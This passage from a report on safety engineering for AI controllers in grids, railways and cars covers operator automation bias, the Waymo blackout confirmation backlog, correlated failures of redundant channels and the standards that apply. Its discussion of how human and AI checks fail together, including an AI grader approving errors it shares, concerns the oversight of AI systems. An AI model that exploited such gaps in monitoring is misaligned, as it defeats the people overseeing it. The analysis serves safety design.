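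Air-traffic controllers also sometimes reject good advice. *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors* (2015) describes an earlier experiment in which advice presented as automated was based on each controller's own earlier solutions. The controllers still rejected it in 25 percent of cases. In an emergency, such a refusal can delay an urgent response to a problem with the grid or an aircraft.

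Two findings in *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) suggest that control rooms shouldn't count on expertise alone. Overreliance grew as people used an AI repeatedly, even in short sessions spread over a longer period. People relied on the AI sensibly for easy decisions but far too much for difficult ones. Both findings matter for operators, who use the same tool every day and face their hardest decisions when the grid is in trouble.

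Rare errors are another difficulty, because operators get little practice at catching them. *Inhibitory Cognitive Control Allows Automated Advice to Improve Accuracy While Minimizing Misuse* modelled how 24 people judged whether aircraft would come too close together, with 2,400 decisions each. Their automated aid was wrong 10 percent of the time, which gave them regular practice at catching errors. If a control-room AI were wrong once in 1,000 proposals and an operator reviewed 20 per shift, the operator would see a wrong one about every 50 shifts.

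Overall accuracy can also hide a dangerous change in the kind of mistakes people make. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, tested two ways of presenting AI support on 290 people. One recommended an answer, and the other gave users hypotheses to weigh. Performance was identical, but recommendations led people to require less evidence before deciding and changed the distribution of their errors.

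To see why this matters, suppose an operator reviews 100 good and 100 bad proposals and refuses those that look suspicious enough. Bad proposals look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap. If suspicion follows a bell curve in each group, with the averages two standard deviations apart, two operators with the same ability to tell the groups apart could get these results:

| Operator | Bad proposals approved | Good proposals refused | Total errors |
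|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses readily | 7 | 31 | 38 |
| Refuses reluctantly | 31 | 7 | 38 |

Both operators make 38 errors, so they would score equally on a test of accuracy. But the reluctant operator lets through more than four times as many bad proposals. Which operator is better depends on the situation. Refusing a good plan the evening before may only create some extra work, while refusing a good remedy for an overload may cause a blackout.

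### Studies of grid operators and controllers

Few experiments have tested how grid operators use AI advice. In *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) gave one pilot participant a neural network that recommended ways to keep a simulated grid N-1 secure. They recorded the participant's heart rhythm as a sign of mental workload and asked about trust and effort in questionnaires. They also measured the time taken, the number and size of control actions, and how far the grid exceeded its limits.

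The pilot shows how to run such a study, but with only one participant it can't measure how often operators follow bad advice. Wenskovitch and colleagues also point out that a grid problem may have several acceptable solutions, so it's hard to say which response is correct. This is also a problem for experiments on automation bias, because their designers must know which advice is wrong.

*Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools in power grid operations* (Svensson, Borell and Osvalder, 2026) reports questionnaire answers from 15 Nordic grid operators. The operators considered automation essential because variable generation requires more active balancing. They also worried about its reliability, stress and the skills they would need. Past experience with too many tools and with outdated systems had made them hesitant. Their answers describe attitudes, and they may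 act differently when a wrong recommendation appears on the screen.

AI4REALNET, the European project behind the competition that Krame Kadurha and colleagues entered, plans to test operators in power grids, railways and air traffic. The EU's research service CORDIS reports in *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation* that by September 2025 the project had defined 62 performance indicators, 12 scenarios, and procedures for measuring workload and trust. CORDIS gives no results from experiments with operators.

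Aviation studies have somewhat larger samples. Unmanned Airspace describes a three-day experiment in which eight air-traffic controllers, each with more than ten years' experience, separated simulated traffic with and without AI advice. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) tested 32 professional pilots who had to divert to another airport. Some had a tool that recommended an option, and others had one that supported their thinking throughout the decision. Continuous support helped pilots consider matters beyond the system's limits, and they decided faster when that support was combined with recommendations.

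No large experiment on automation bias among grid, rail or air-traffic operators appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. The evidence for human approval as a safeguard in these jobs therefore comes mostly from small studies and from studies of people in other settings.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco tested human confirmation across a fleet of AI-driven cars. The outage affected up to 130,000 customers, according to Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Traffic lights went dark at major junctions, and videos showed several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

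Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the failure to a backlog of confirmation requests. Its cars treat a traffic light that is out as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation before proceeding. During the blackout, many cars sent requests at about the same time. Some answers came late, and the waiting cars added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets.

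City officials were urging residents to stay off the streets, and police directed traffic at some junctions. Waymo paused its service in the area, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

Smith points out that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff may have needed to free particular cars first. Remote assistance that handles each car separately may not show staff which cars those are.

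Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. This suggests the driving software could usually handle them, but it doesn't give a failure rate, because Waymo doesn't say how many cars stalled, how many sent requests for help or how long they waited. Waymo also attributes the gridlock mainly to the size of the power cut and the number of dead signals. This is plausible, but the company has an interest in saying so, and it gives no figures showing how much its own cars contributed. The city's traffic records or a regulator's inquiry could supply some of those figures.

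Afterwards, Waymo began updating its whole fleet with more information about regional power cuts so that cars could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also promised to revise its emergency procedures, coordinate more closely with the city and continue training police and fire crews to deal with its cars. Smart Cities Dive reported in January 2026 that Waymo was rolling out the update.

Waymo said it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. If the update leads to fewer requests, the cars will make more decisions at dark junctions without a person. That should reduce congestion, but it also removes the human check from some cases where the software is unsure. Whether this is safer overall depends on how often people corrected the cars, which Waymo hasn't published.

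### A queue of requests

A backlog of requests can grow quickly. Suppose a fleet sends 100 requests a minute and each takes half a minute to answer. One person can answer two a minute, so the company needs 50 people. If only 30 are on duty, they answer 60 a minute and the backlog grows by 40 a minute.

In general, if *λ* is the number of requests per minute, *s* the minutes each one takes and *c* the number of staff, the company needs at least *λs* staff. With fewer, the backlog grows by *λ* − *c*/*s* requests a minute. A new request waits the backlog divided by *c*/*s*, in minutes.

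| Time since the surge began | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 200 | 3.3 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 400 | 6.7 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 800 | 13.3 minutes |

The table assumes a constant flow of requests. A stopped car sends no new ones, which would slow the growth, but it may block other cars that then need help. Even 50 people would be too few in practice, because requests arrive unevenly and a fully occupied team can't catch up after a busy minute.

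On an ordinary day, the same fleet might send six requests a minute, which three people could answer. A team of 30, ten times the normal need, would seem excessive but would still be too small to keep up in the blackout. A car sends a request when it encounters something unusual, and a blackout, flood or earthquake causes many cars to do so at once. Confirmation requests therefore cluster in the emergencies they were designed for, so average demand is a poor guide to how many staff a company needs.

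One remedy is to let a single answer cover many requests. If 40 cars are waiting at four dark junctions, ten at each, a person could make four decisions instead of 40. But one wrong answer would then send ten cars into a junction. Staff could also answer the most urgent requests first, such as those from cars blocking a fire station or standing on tram tracks.

The controller also needs a rule for what to do when no one answers. A car that asks for confirmation before it reaches a junction still has room to pull over and wait, which it would not have in the middle of the junction. Engineers can work out the longest tolerable wait for each type of request and test whether staff can answer within that time during a surge. A drill with ten times the usual number of requests would show this better than months of ordinary service.

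The same calculation applies to grid operators in a storm. If six lines become overloaded within one five-minute step and each needs the 238 seconds of attention worked out above, the control room needs five operators for that task alone. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* proposes an AI agent that raises an alarm early when it has little confidence in its actions, so that the operator isn't drawn in at the last moment. This can spread out the work when an overload builds up over an hour. But lightning can strike without warning, so the grid also needs automatic protection that works while the operators are still reading.

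## Why redundant channels fail together

A second channel reduces harm only if it works when the main channel fails. Its everyday failure rate is a poor guide to this, because the situation that makes an AI controller fail may also make the runtime check, the backup controller or the operator reading the same screen fail. Most of the theory and evidence on this problem comes from conventional software, but researchers have recently begun to measure it in machine-learning models.

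### The probability of a joint failure

Engineers call each occasion on which a channel has to act correctly a demand. Let *A* be 1 if channel A fails on a demand and 0 if it works, and define *B* in the same way for channel B. The product *AB* is 1 only when both fail, so the probability of a joint failure is the average of *AB*. The covariance of *A* and *B* is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Rearranging this definition gives

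P(both fail) = *p*<sub>A</sub>*p*<sub>B</sub> + cov(*A*, *B*),

where *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub> are the channels' failure rates. The covariance is zero if the failures are independent, and positive if a failure of A makes a failure of B more likely.

If two channels each fail once in 1,000 demands and their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million demands. But if 5 percent of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a bad reading from a shared sensor, that cause produces 50 joint failures per million demands. The remaining independent failures coincide about once per million demands, bringing the total to about 51. Each channel still fails on only 0.1 percent of all demands, but when one fails, the other also fails 5.1 percent of the time.

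If *β* is the share of failures with a common cause, and both channels have failure rate *p*, the rate at which both fail together is *βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)².

| Share of failures with a common cause | Joint failures per million demands | Improvement over one channel |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1,000 times |
| 1% | 11 | 91 times |
| 5% | 51 | 20 times |
| 10% | 101 | 10 times |
| 100% | 1,000 | None |

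A third channel hardly helps if the common cause disables it too. In the railway example of two-out-of-three voting, independent errors produced a wrong majority about three times in a million. If 5 percent of each channel's errors came from a cause that affected all three, a wrong majority would occur about 53 times in a million. This is slightly worse than the failure rate for two channels when either can stop the train.

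### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Duplicating hardware protects well against wear because two parts seldom wear out at the same moment. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that the same conclusion doesn't follow for software, whose failures come from design faults. N-version programming tries to solve this by having separate teams write programs from the same specification. A voter then compares the programs' outputs and uses the majority result.

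In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that decided from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

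Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9 percent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if their failures had been independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

The size of the effect varied greatly between pairs:

| Pair of programs | Failures of each, per million tests | Joint failures expected if independent | Joint failures observed |
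|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 22 | 2,297 and 9,656 | 22 | 52 |
| 3 and 20 | 2,297 and 936 | 2 | 325 |
| 7 and 12 | 71 and 427 | 0.03 | 71 |

Program 12 would have been useless as a backup for program 7, because it failed every time program 7 did. The two came from different universities, so using separate teams had not prevented them from failing together.

Some of the shared mistakes were in geometry. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of these cases. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and all 37 failures coincided with failures of the first program. A shared mistake doesn't always cause so many joint failures. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is unreliable at limited precision, but this made programs fail together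 on only eight inputs.

### Evidence that diversity still helps

Knight and Leveson's counts also support using different programs, even though the programs' failures were not independent. A program chosen at random failed an average of 702 times in the million tests, while a random pair failed together an average of 13 times. Joint failures were about 36 times as frequent as independence predicts, but a single program still failed 54 times as often as a pair failed together.

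The count of 13 may also overstate the danger. Each program had to produce 241 results per test, most of them intermediate steps, and the researchers recorded a failure if any one was wrong. Two programs could therefore fail on the same input with different wrong results. A system that compares the results would detect the difference and could stop if it has a safe state. Swedish State Railways used two programs in this way to control points and signals around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the results differed.

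Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. The result does call for caution, because the experiment covered a single problem, the longest program had about 1,000 lines, and most of the students had less than a year of work experience. Knight and Leveson themselves wrote that the result might not extend to other programs and that diversity could still be a solution, but they recommended against using N-version programming in systems where lives depend on it until more evidence was available.

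Evidence that redundant channels fail independently is difficult to get. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the very high reliability that life-critical systems need. To show with 95 percent confidence that two channels fail together less than once in a million demands, engineers would need about three million demands without a joint failure. For once in a billion, they would need about three billion. They could avoid these tests by multiplying the channels' separately measured failure rates, but that calculation assumes the channels fail independently.

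### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Programmers working separately can still write programs that fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Knight and Leveson raised this possibility after they asked student programmers which parts of the problem had given them the most trouble and got very similar answers.

Redundant programs can fail together much more often than independence would predict. Suppose that one input in 100 is hard, that each program has a one-in-ten chance of failing on a hard input, and that no program fails on the others. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000 overall. If two programs fail independently on hard inputs, they both fail on one hard input in 100, which is one input in 10,000 overall. This is 100 times the one-in-a-million rate expected if their failures were independent across all inputs.

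To put this in general terms, let *θ*(*x*) be the probability that a program fails on input *x*. Two separately written programs both fail on it with probability *θ*(*x*)². The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so

P(both fail) = (average of *θ*)² + variance of *θ*.

The covariance term is now the variance in difficulty. It is zero only if every input is equally hard.

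If the two channels work by different methods, each has its own pattern of difficulty, and the last term becomes the covariance between the two patterns. This covariance can be negative, in which case the channels fail together less often than independent ones would. For example, darkness is hard for a camera but not for lidar, which supplies its own light. A designer therefore needs a second channel with different weaknesses, and another team using the same method may not provide one.

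### A channel simple enough to be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, propose a way to avoid estimating the covariance. They pair a complex channel A, for which engineers can claim only a failure rate, with a channel B so simple and thoroughly analysed that it may be perfect, meaning that it never fails in operation.

The argument takes three steps. The system fails only if A and B both fail. B can fail only if it is imperfect. And whether B is imperfect was settled when engineers built it, so a demand that is hard for A doesn't change the answer. This permits a multiplication that would be wrong for two failure rates:

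P(both fail) ≤ *p*<sub>A</sub> × P(B is not perfect).

If A fails once in 1,000 demands and engineers are 99 percent sure that B is perfect, the upper bound is 10 joint failures per million demands. This bound is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does.

An AI controller fits the role of A well because the argument uses only A's failure rate. But that rate has to apply to the conditions in which the system operates, and the learned agents tested on Dutch grid data became less reliable on later days. A range limit or a braking curve suits the role of B because engineers can analyse it completely. A neural network is far too complex for anyone to plausibly claim that it is perfect.

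The 99 percent is the weakest part of the argument because it expresses confidence in one particular program, which no series of tests measures directly. In *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues make the less demanding assumption that B is "quasi-perfect".

Even perfect logic does not protect against false data. At Fort Totten, a flawless braking calculation would still have let the train continue, because the track circuit reported an occupied section as vacant. Littlewood and Rushby also assume that either channel can bring the system to a safe state. A grid as a whole has no such state, so its second channel must find an action that keeps the power on. That requires more complicated logic, which is harder to prove perfect.

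### The alarm failure before the 2003 blackout

Two well-documented infrastructure failures show how a backup can fail for the same reason as the equipment it replaces. Neither involved AI.

On 14 August 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stalled while processing an alarm, and new data piled up behind it.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | The last valid alarm arrived |
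| 14:41 | The primary server failed, and its programs moved to a backup server |
| 14:54 | The backup server failed too |
| 15:05 | A high-voltage line touched a tree and disconnected, without an alarm |
| 15:08 | Computer staff finished restarting the primary server, but the alarm software stayed frozen |
| 15:32 | A second line touched a tree and disconnected |
| 15:41 | A third did the same |
| 15:42 | An operator told the computer staff that the alarms weren't working |

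FirstEnergy's backup server had no separate alarm program. The automatic transfer moved the stalled program to it unchanged, and the backup failed after 13 minutes. The failing servers paged the computer staff, who didn't tell the operators. The system also didn't alert the operators that its alarms had stopped working, so they took the silence to mean that the grid was healthy. Neighbouring companies phoned with correct information about FirstEnergy's lines, but the operators didn't recognize the growing problem.

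The three lines also failed from a common cause. They were carrying 44, 88 and 93 percent of their emergency limits when each touched an overgrown tree. N-1 security covers the loss of only one line, after which operators are supposed to adjust the grid so that it can survive another. These three failed within 36 minutes, and without alarms FirstEnergy's operators didn't know they needed to adjust anything. The failures eventually cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

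### The UK air-traffic failure of August 2023

On 28 August 2023, both of the systems that processed flight plans for NATS, Britain's main air-traffic control company, shut down because of a single flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), by a panel that the British aviation regulator appointed, describes the sequence:

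1. The primary system looked for the point where the route left UK airspace. It rejected two candidates because they were missing from the airline's original plan.
2. The next candidate was Deauville in France, which has the code DVL. The original plan did contain DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota.
3. The software accepted the match and produced a route that left UK airspace before entering it. It treated the data as corrupt and disconnected itself, so that no false information would reach controllers.
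4. The secondary system took over, received the same plan and disconnected itself for the same reason.

All this took about 20 seconds. Staff then had to enter plans by hand, at about 60 an hour instead of the usual 800 or so. The failure affected more than 700,000 passengers and others, and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million. The panel found no reports of resulting safety incidents. The shutdown kept false data from the controllers, so the harm was delay and expense.

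The two systems had separate rooms, power supplies and data feeds, but ran the same software on the same type of hardware. That arrangement protects against a broken computer but not against a software fault, for which *β* is 100 percent. Ordinary use had not revealed the fault. NATS reports that the software had processed more than 15 million plans and that the failure required a combination of six features in one plan. NATS's design requirements had covered duplicate codes, but the manufacturer left the logic for handling them out of the program.

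NATS told the CAA panel that the main obstacle to using different software in the two systems was the cost of developing, integrating and checking it. It would have been cheaper to keep the message that had just stopped the primary system from reaching the secondary. The manufacturer agreed in hindsight that it should have done this. NATS objected that the software couldn't determine whether one plan or many were faulty, which made a complete stop the safest response. The panel still thought the design should have handled faulty data better, for example by quarantining it.

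### Correlated errors in machine-learning models

In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) measured how often several object detectors are wrong about the same object. They took 2,000 images from each of five cameras on a simulated car. They counted both missed objects and reports of objects that weren't there as errors.

| Channels | Objects that every channel got wrong |
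|---|---|
| One detector, one camera | 19.4% |
| Same detector, two cameras 30 cm apart | 15.5% |
| Two detectors from the same family, one camera | 14.5% |
| Two detectors of different designs, one camera | 9.6% |
| Best of the 21 pairs of detectors tested | 7.1% |
| Five different detectors, one camera | 4.4% |

Two independent channels that each got 19.4 percent of objects wrong would both be wrong on about 3.8 percent. With a camera added to the same detector, the rate was still about four times that. Different designs did much better, but even five of them together shared more errors than two independent channels would.

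These percentages are the most that combining the detectors could achieve, and reaching them would require knowing which detector was right each time. Real rules gained less. On a standard score that rewards finding objects and penalizes false reports, the best single detector scored 0.588. Four detectors scored 0.609 when at least half had to agree on an object, but adding a fifth lowered the score to 0.559. A safety channel may still benefit more than these scores suggest, because missing a person usually does more harm than braking unnecessarily.

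Language models also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. This suggests that models may become less diverse as they improve.

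Kim and colleagues also had models grade each other. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves because they marked wrong answers as correct whenever they would have given the same answers. An AI model that checks another's proposals for a power grid could similarly approve a wrong proposal because it would have made the same one.

Majority voting doesn't necessarily help. In a test of 15 models in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), the majority was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent. When models failed on the same question, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average.

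Models from different companies also tend to make similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three companies' models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

None of these language-model tests involved controlling equipment, and their main figures can't be converted directly into a joint failure rate. For example, the rate at which two models agree when both are wrong leaves out how often both are wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure closer to what a safety engineer needs. It is the share of cases in which two models give the same wrong answer, out of all cases in which at least one is wrong.

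Language models have made it cheap to write many versions of a program, which has revived interest in N-version programming, according to the blog post *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). If one model writes all the versions, they may all contain its habitual mistakes.

### Shared training data, sensors and maps

Two models trained on the same data can fail on the same inputs. If the training images contain few people pushing bicycles across dark roads, two detectors with different designs may both miss such a person. Labeling can also introduce a shared error. If the people who label the images consistently leave out children partly hidden by parked cars, both models learn to ignore such children. Testing the detectors on images from the same collection won't reveal this, because the test labels contain the same omission.

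A shared sensor can mislead two programs that have nothing else in common. In the earlier voltage example, the broken sensor would have misled a physics-based calculation just as it misled the AI. Two separate sensors can also fail from the same cause, such as ice, the loss of a shared power supply or a technician who calibrates both incorrectly.

A map can do the same to automated cars. If the map is missing a junction's new stop line, the main software and the backup may both drive through without stopping. The equivalent in a grid is the network model, which records the lines in service and the positions of the switches. If the model still shows a line as in service after a crew has taken it out for repair, an AI controller may propose sending power along that line, and a power-flow check that uses the same model will approve the proposal.

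### Copies, different models and physics-based checks

A designer can look for dependencies that two channels share by listing everything each channel depends on and marking what appears in both lists. The amount of overlap differs greatly between types of second channel.

| Second channel | Protects against | Fails along with the AI when |
|---|---|---|
| Identical copy of the AI | Broken computers and power supplies | An input triggers a fault in the software |
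| Different AI model | Errors peculiar to one model | The case is hard for both, or missing from both sets of training data |
| Physics-based check | Learned errors, including those in unfamiliar situations | The readings, network model or physical assumptions are wrong |

Nobody appears to have measured all three side by side on a grid or railway, but an invented example illustrates the differences. Suppose flaws in an AI controller's software cause it to propose a dangerous action once in 1,000 demands. An identical copy with the same inputs would agree every time, so the two would fail together 1,000 times per million demands. A different model that failed equally often and shared 5 percent of its failures with the AI would fail together with it about 51 times per million.

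If engineers are 99 percent sure that a physics-based check is perfect, Littlewood and Rushby's bound is 10 failures per million demands. If errors in shared readings also mislead both channels once in 100,000 demands, they add another 10 failures per million, for a total of at most 20.

Further analysis of the program might raise confidence in it to 99.9 percent, which would lower the total to 11. Cutting the shared sensor errors tenfold would also lower it to 11, and doing both would lower it to 2. So once engineers have checked the program thoroughly, a separate sensor helps more than another proof.

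## What standards and laws ask of the second channel

Functional-safety standards specify how reliable a protective function must be and what evidence a company needs before relying on it. The main standard, IEC 61508, covers electronic safety equipment in general, while railways and car makers have their own standards. These standards all predate the use of machine learning in control, and their committees are still working out how to treat it.

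### Safety integrity levels

A safety integrity level (SIL) grades a particular safety function, such as disconnecting a battery before it overcharges, on a scale from 1 to 4, with 4 the most demanding. The level limits the share of demands on which the function may fail if it acts only rarely, or its dangerous failures per hour if it works continuously.

| Level | Must fail on fewer than | Or fail dangerously less than once in | Failure-free test demands needed for 95% confidence |
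|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 demand in 10 | 100,000 hours | 30 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 million hours | 300 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 million hours | 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 million hours | 30,000 |

The last column applies to functions that act rarely, and only if the test demands are independent and resemble the real ones. For a continuous function, demonstrating even SIL 1 would take about 300,000 hours of failure-free testing, or 34 years on one machine.

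Passing such a test is not enough to reach the level. Software fails through design mistakes, so the standards also prescribe methods for specifying, designing, reviewing and testing it, with stricter methods at higher levels. These methods suit neural networks badly because training, rather than a written specification, determines most of what a network does.

### A worked allocation

In an invented example, an AI decides when a large grid battery charges and discharges. Overcharging could start a fire, and the company tolerates at most one such fire in 2,000 years. A conventional relay with its own sensors disconnects the battery before it overcharges. The company works out the relay's level in three steps:

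1. It claims no reliability for the AI and assumes that the AI will try to overcharge the battery once a year.
2. It divides the tolerable rate of fires by the rate of demands. One in 2,000 years divided by one a year means the relay may fail on at most one demand in 2,000.
3. It looks up the level. One in 2,000 lies between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000, so the relay has to meet SIL 3.

The safety claim depends entirely on the relay. As with a Simplex backup, the company can retrain the AI without reassessing the relay, as long as the AI cannot change the relay's settings or readings.

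The first step still relies on an unstated claim that the AI will try to overcharge the battery at most once a year. If it tried every week, the same relay would allow a fire about once in 38 years. To remove that claim, the company could have the relay lock the AI out for a year at the first trip. Conventional equipment would then enforce the limit of one demand a year, however badly the AI behaved.

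Suppose the company instead proposes two cheaper protection channels that each fail on one demand in 50. If they fail independently, both fail on one demand in 2,500, which meets the target. But if 5 percent of each channel's failures have a common cause, both fail on about one demand in 735, which misses it. Functional-safety standards therefore allow a company to divide a requirement between channels only after it has shown that they are independent. Even then, the combined system must satisfy SIL 3's rules on development as well as the failure target.

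ISO 26262, the standard for electronics in road vehicles, has a similar scheme with levels from A to D. Developers can divide a level D requirement between two independent channels at level B. They can also assign the whole requirement to one channel and develop the other under ordinary quality management, which carries no safety claim. The second option matches the battery example, with a learned driver in place of the AI and a conventional braking channel in place of the relay.

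### What the general standards say about AI

The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. In 2024, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety that gives advice but no binding requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces it unchanged. The report notes that established functional-safety standards don't cover AI and that some forbid it.

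TR 5469 first sorts AI by its role, which it calls the usage level. The examples in this table are illustrations.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Part of the safety equipment, with or without power to decide | Detecting a person and triggering the brakes |
| B | Used only while engineers develop the safety equipment | Helping to write the relay's software |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | Charging the battery in a way that determines how often the relay must act |
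| D | Outside the safety function, and separated so that it cannot affect it | Forecasting prices on an isolated computer |

It then sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop class I technology, such as a simple linear formula whose numbers they can check, using existing standards. Class II needs additional methods, which can show that the AI has the required properties. For class III, no known set of methods is sufficient. Deep neural networks usually belong to class II or III.

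At usage levels A to C, class III technology has no accepted route to approval. At level D any class is acceptable, because the separation provides the protection. Level D is also the only level where the scheme allows an AI to keep learning during operation. A company that wants to use an opaque or continuously learning controller therefore has a strong reason to isolate it completely. In the battery example, the AI starts at level C because its behaviour determines the demand rate, and the lockout moves it closer to D.

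TR 5469 favors designing the system to tolerate the AI's failures over relying only on a better AI. It describes conventional backups, supervisors that keep the AI's outputs within limits, and redundant models that vote. It also warns that limits can be so tight that the AI just imitates the limiter, which defeats the purpose of installing it.

Its advice on redundant networks is less convincing. It suggests using simulation to show that they have no common-cause failures, but a simulator that omits a hazard will omit it from every network's tests.

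The successor, TS 22440, will have separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. According to ISO/IEC, the examples part was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. No final version of the requirements appears to be out.

That matters for the third edition of IEC 61508, whose draft scope appears in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*. The new edition would cover class I software on its own and class II software only together with TS 22440. It gives no such route for class III software, although the hardware that runs that software can have a SIL. The hardware part also gains requirements on common-cause failures, and IEC lists 13 November 2026 as the date when voting on that part closes. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date for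 the edition.

### Railways and road vehicles

The European standard for railway software, EN 50716, lists AI and machine learning in its table of techniques for software architecture. In *AI in railway software*, Critical Software interprets this table as prohibiting AI in the architecture at any safety integrity level (SIL). The company sells advice on complying with the standard, but the standards committee's plans also keep AI away from safety functions. According to BSI, the committee plans to include guidance on AI in areas that are not safety-critical and in developers' tools.

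The resulting draft amendment, CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2026), went out for comment in April 2026. It adds advice on AI, including generative AI, but no new technical requirements. A railway that wants to use AI to detect people on the track would therefore still have to build most of its safety argument without relying on the standard.

Car makers have more guidance on AI. ISO 26262 was designed around conventional electronics and software, and ISO/PAS 8800, a specification published in 2024, supplements it for AI. ISO can issue a PAS faster than a full standard. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI's whole life, from choosing training data to monitoring on the road, and calls for a structured argument that the AI is safe enough for its task. Under this specification, developers can assign safety requirements to an AI component, so they don't have to back up every learned channel with a conventional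 one.

### The EU AI Act

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act (2024) apply to AI systems that it classes as high-risk. These include safety components in the management and operation of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. An AI that disconnects an overheating transformer would probably count as a safety component, but one that forecasts demand probably would not.

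An AI that runs the grid in normal operation is harder to classify. The Act's definition of a safety component includes parts whose failure endangers people or property, but its preamble describes safety components of infrastructure as protective systems that the infrastructure can function without. A company could therefore argue that its dispatch AI isn't a safety component, even if an error could black out a city. An AI that checks the dispatch AI would then face stricter rules than the dispatch AI itself. The Act wouldn't apply to a conventional relay, because a relay isn't AI.

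Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate degree. Providers can achieve robustness through technical redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans. The article doesn't require a second channel, let alone one that is conventional or independent of the first. A provider might offer an identical copy of its AI as redundancy, although the copy would repeat every learned error. For grid and road-traffic systems, the provider normally assesses its own compliance, so the system could go into use without anyone else questioning that choice.

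Under Article 14, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output, and stop it in a safe state. The company using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. A grid has no simple safe state, so the stop requirement there means handing control immediately to ordinary automation or an operator.

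Oversight can also add risk. TR 5469 gives the example of a driver who doesn't know there is black ice on the road, doesn't understand why the automated car is going so slowly, and takes over.

Most of the Act's duties don't apply directly to trains or cars, including driverless cars, which are still regulated under vehicle-approval and rail-interoperability laws. When the EU adds rules on AI to those laws, it has to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account. However, a safety component in a city's traffic-signal system can fall under the Act itself.

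None of the high-risk duties applies yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as grids and road traffic, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety laws. Companies can usually show that they comply by following harmonised standards, which the EU recognises for a particular law. In slides from an automation-safety event, ISA (2024) sketched a path to such a standard from TR 5469 through TS 22440. That path was still incomplete in 2026.

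### Mandatory grid rules in North America

NERC's reliability standards are binding, unlike CISA's voluntary guidance. *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, filed with the US Department of Energy in April 2024, reports over 100 standards and over 1,800 organizations that must follow them. In the United States, the federal energy regulator FERC approves the standards, and NERC and six regional bodies enforce them. The standards cover the high-voltage grid and the power stations it depends on, but not local distribution, so they wouldn't apply to an AI that adjusts the voltage for a few hundred homes.

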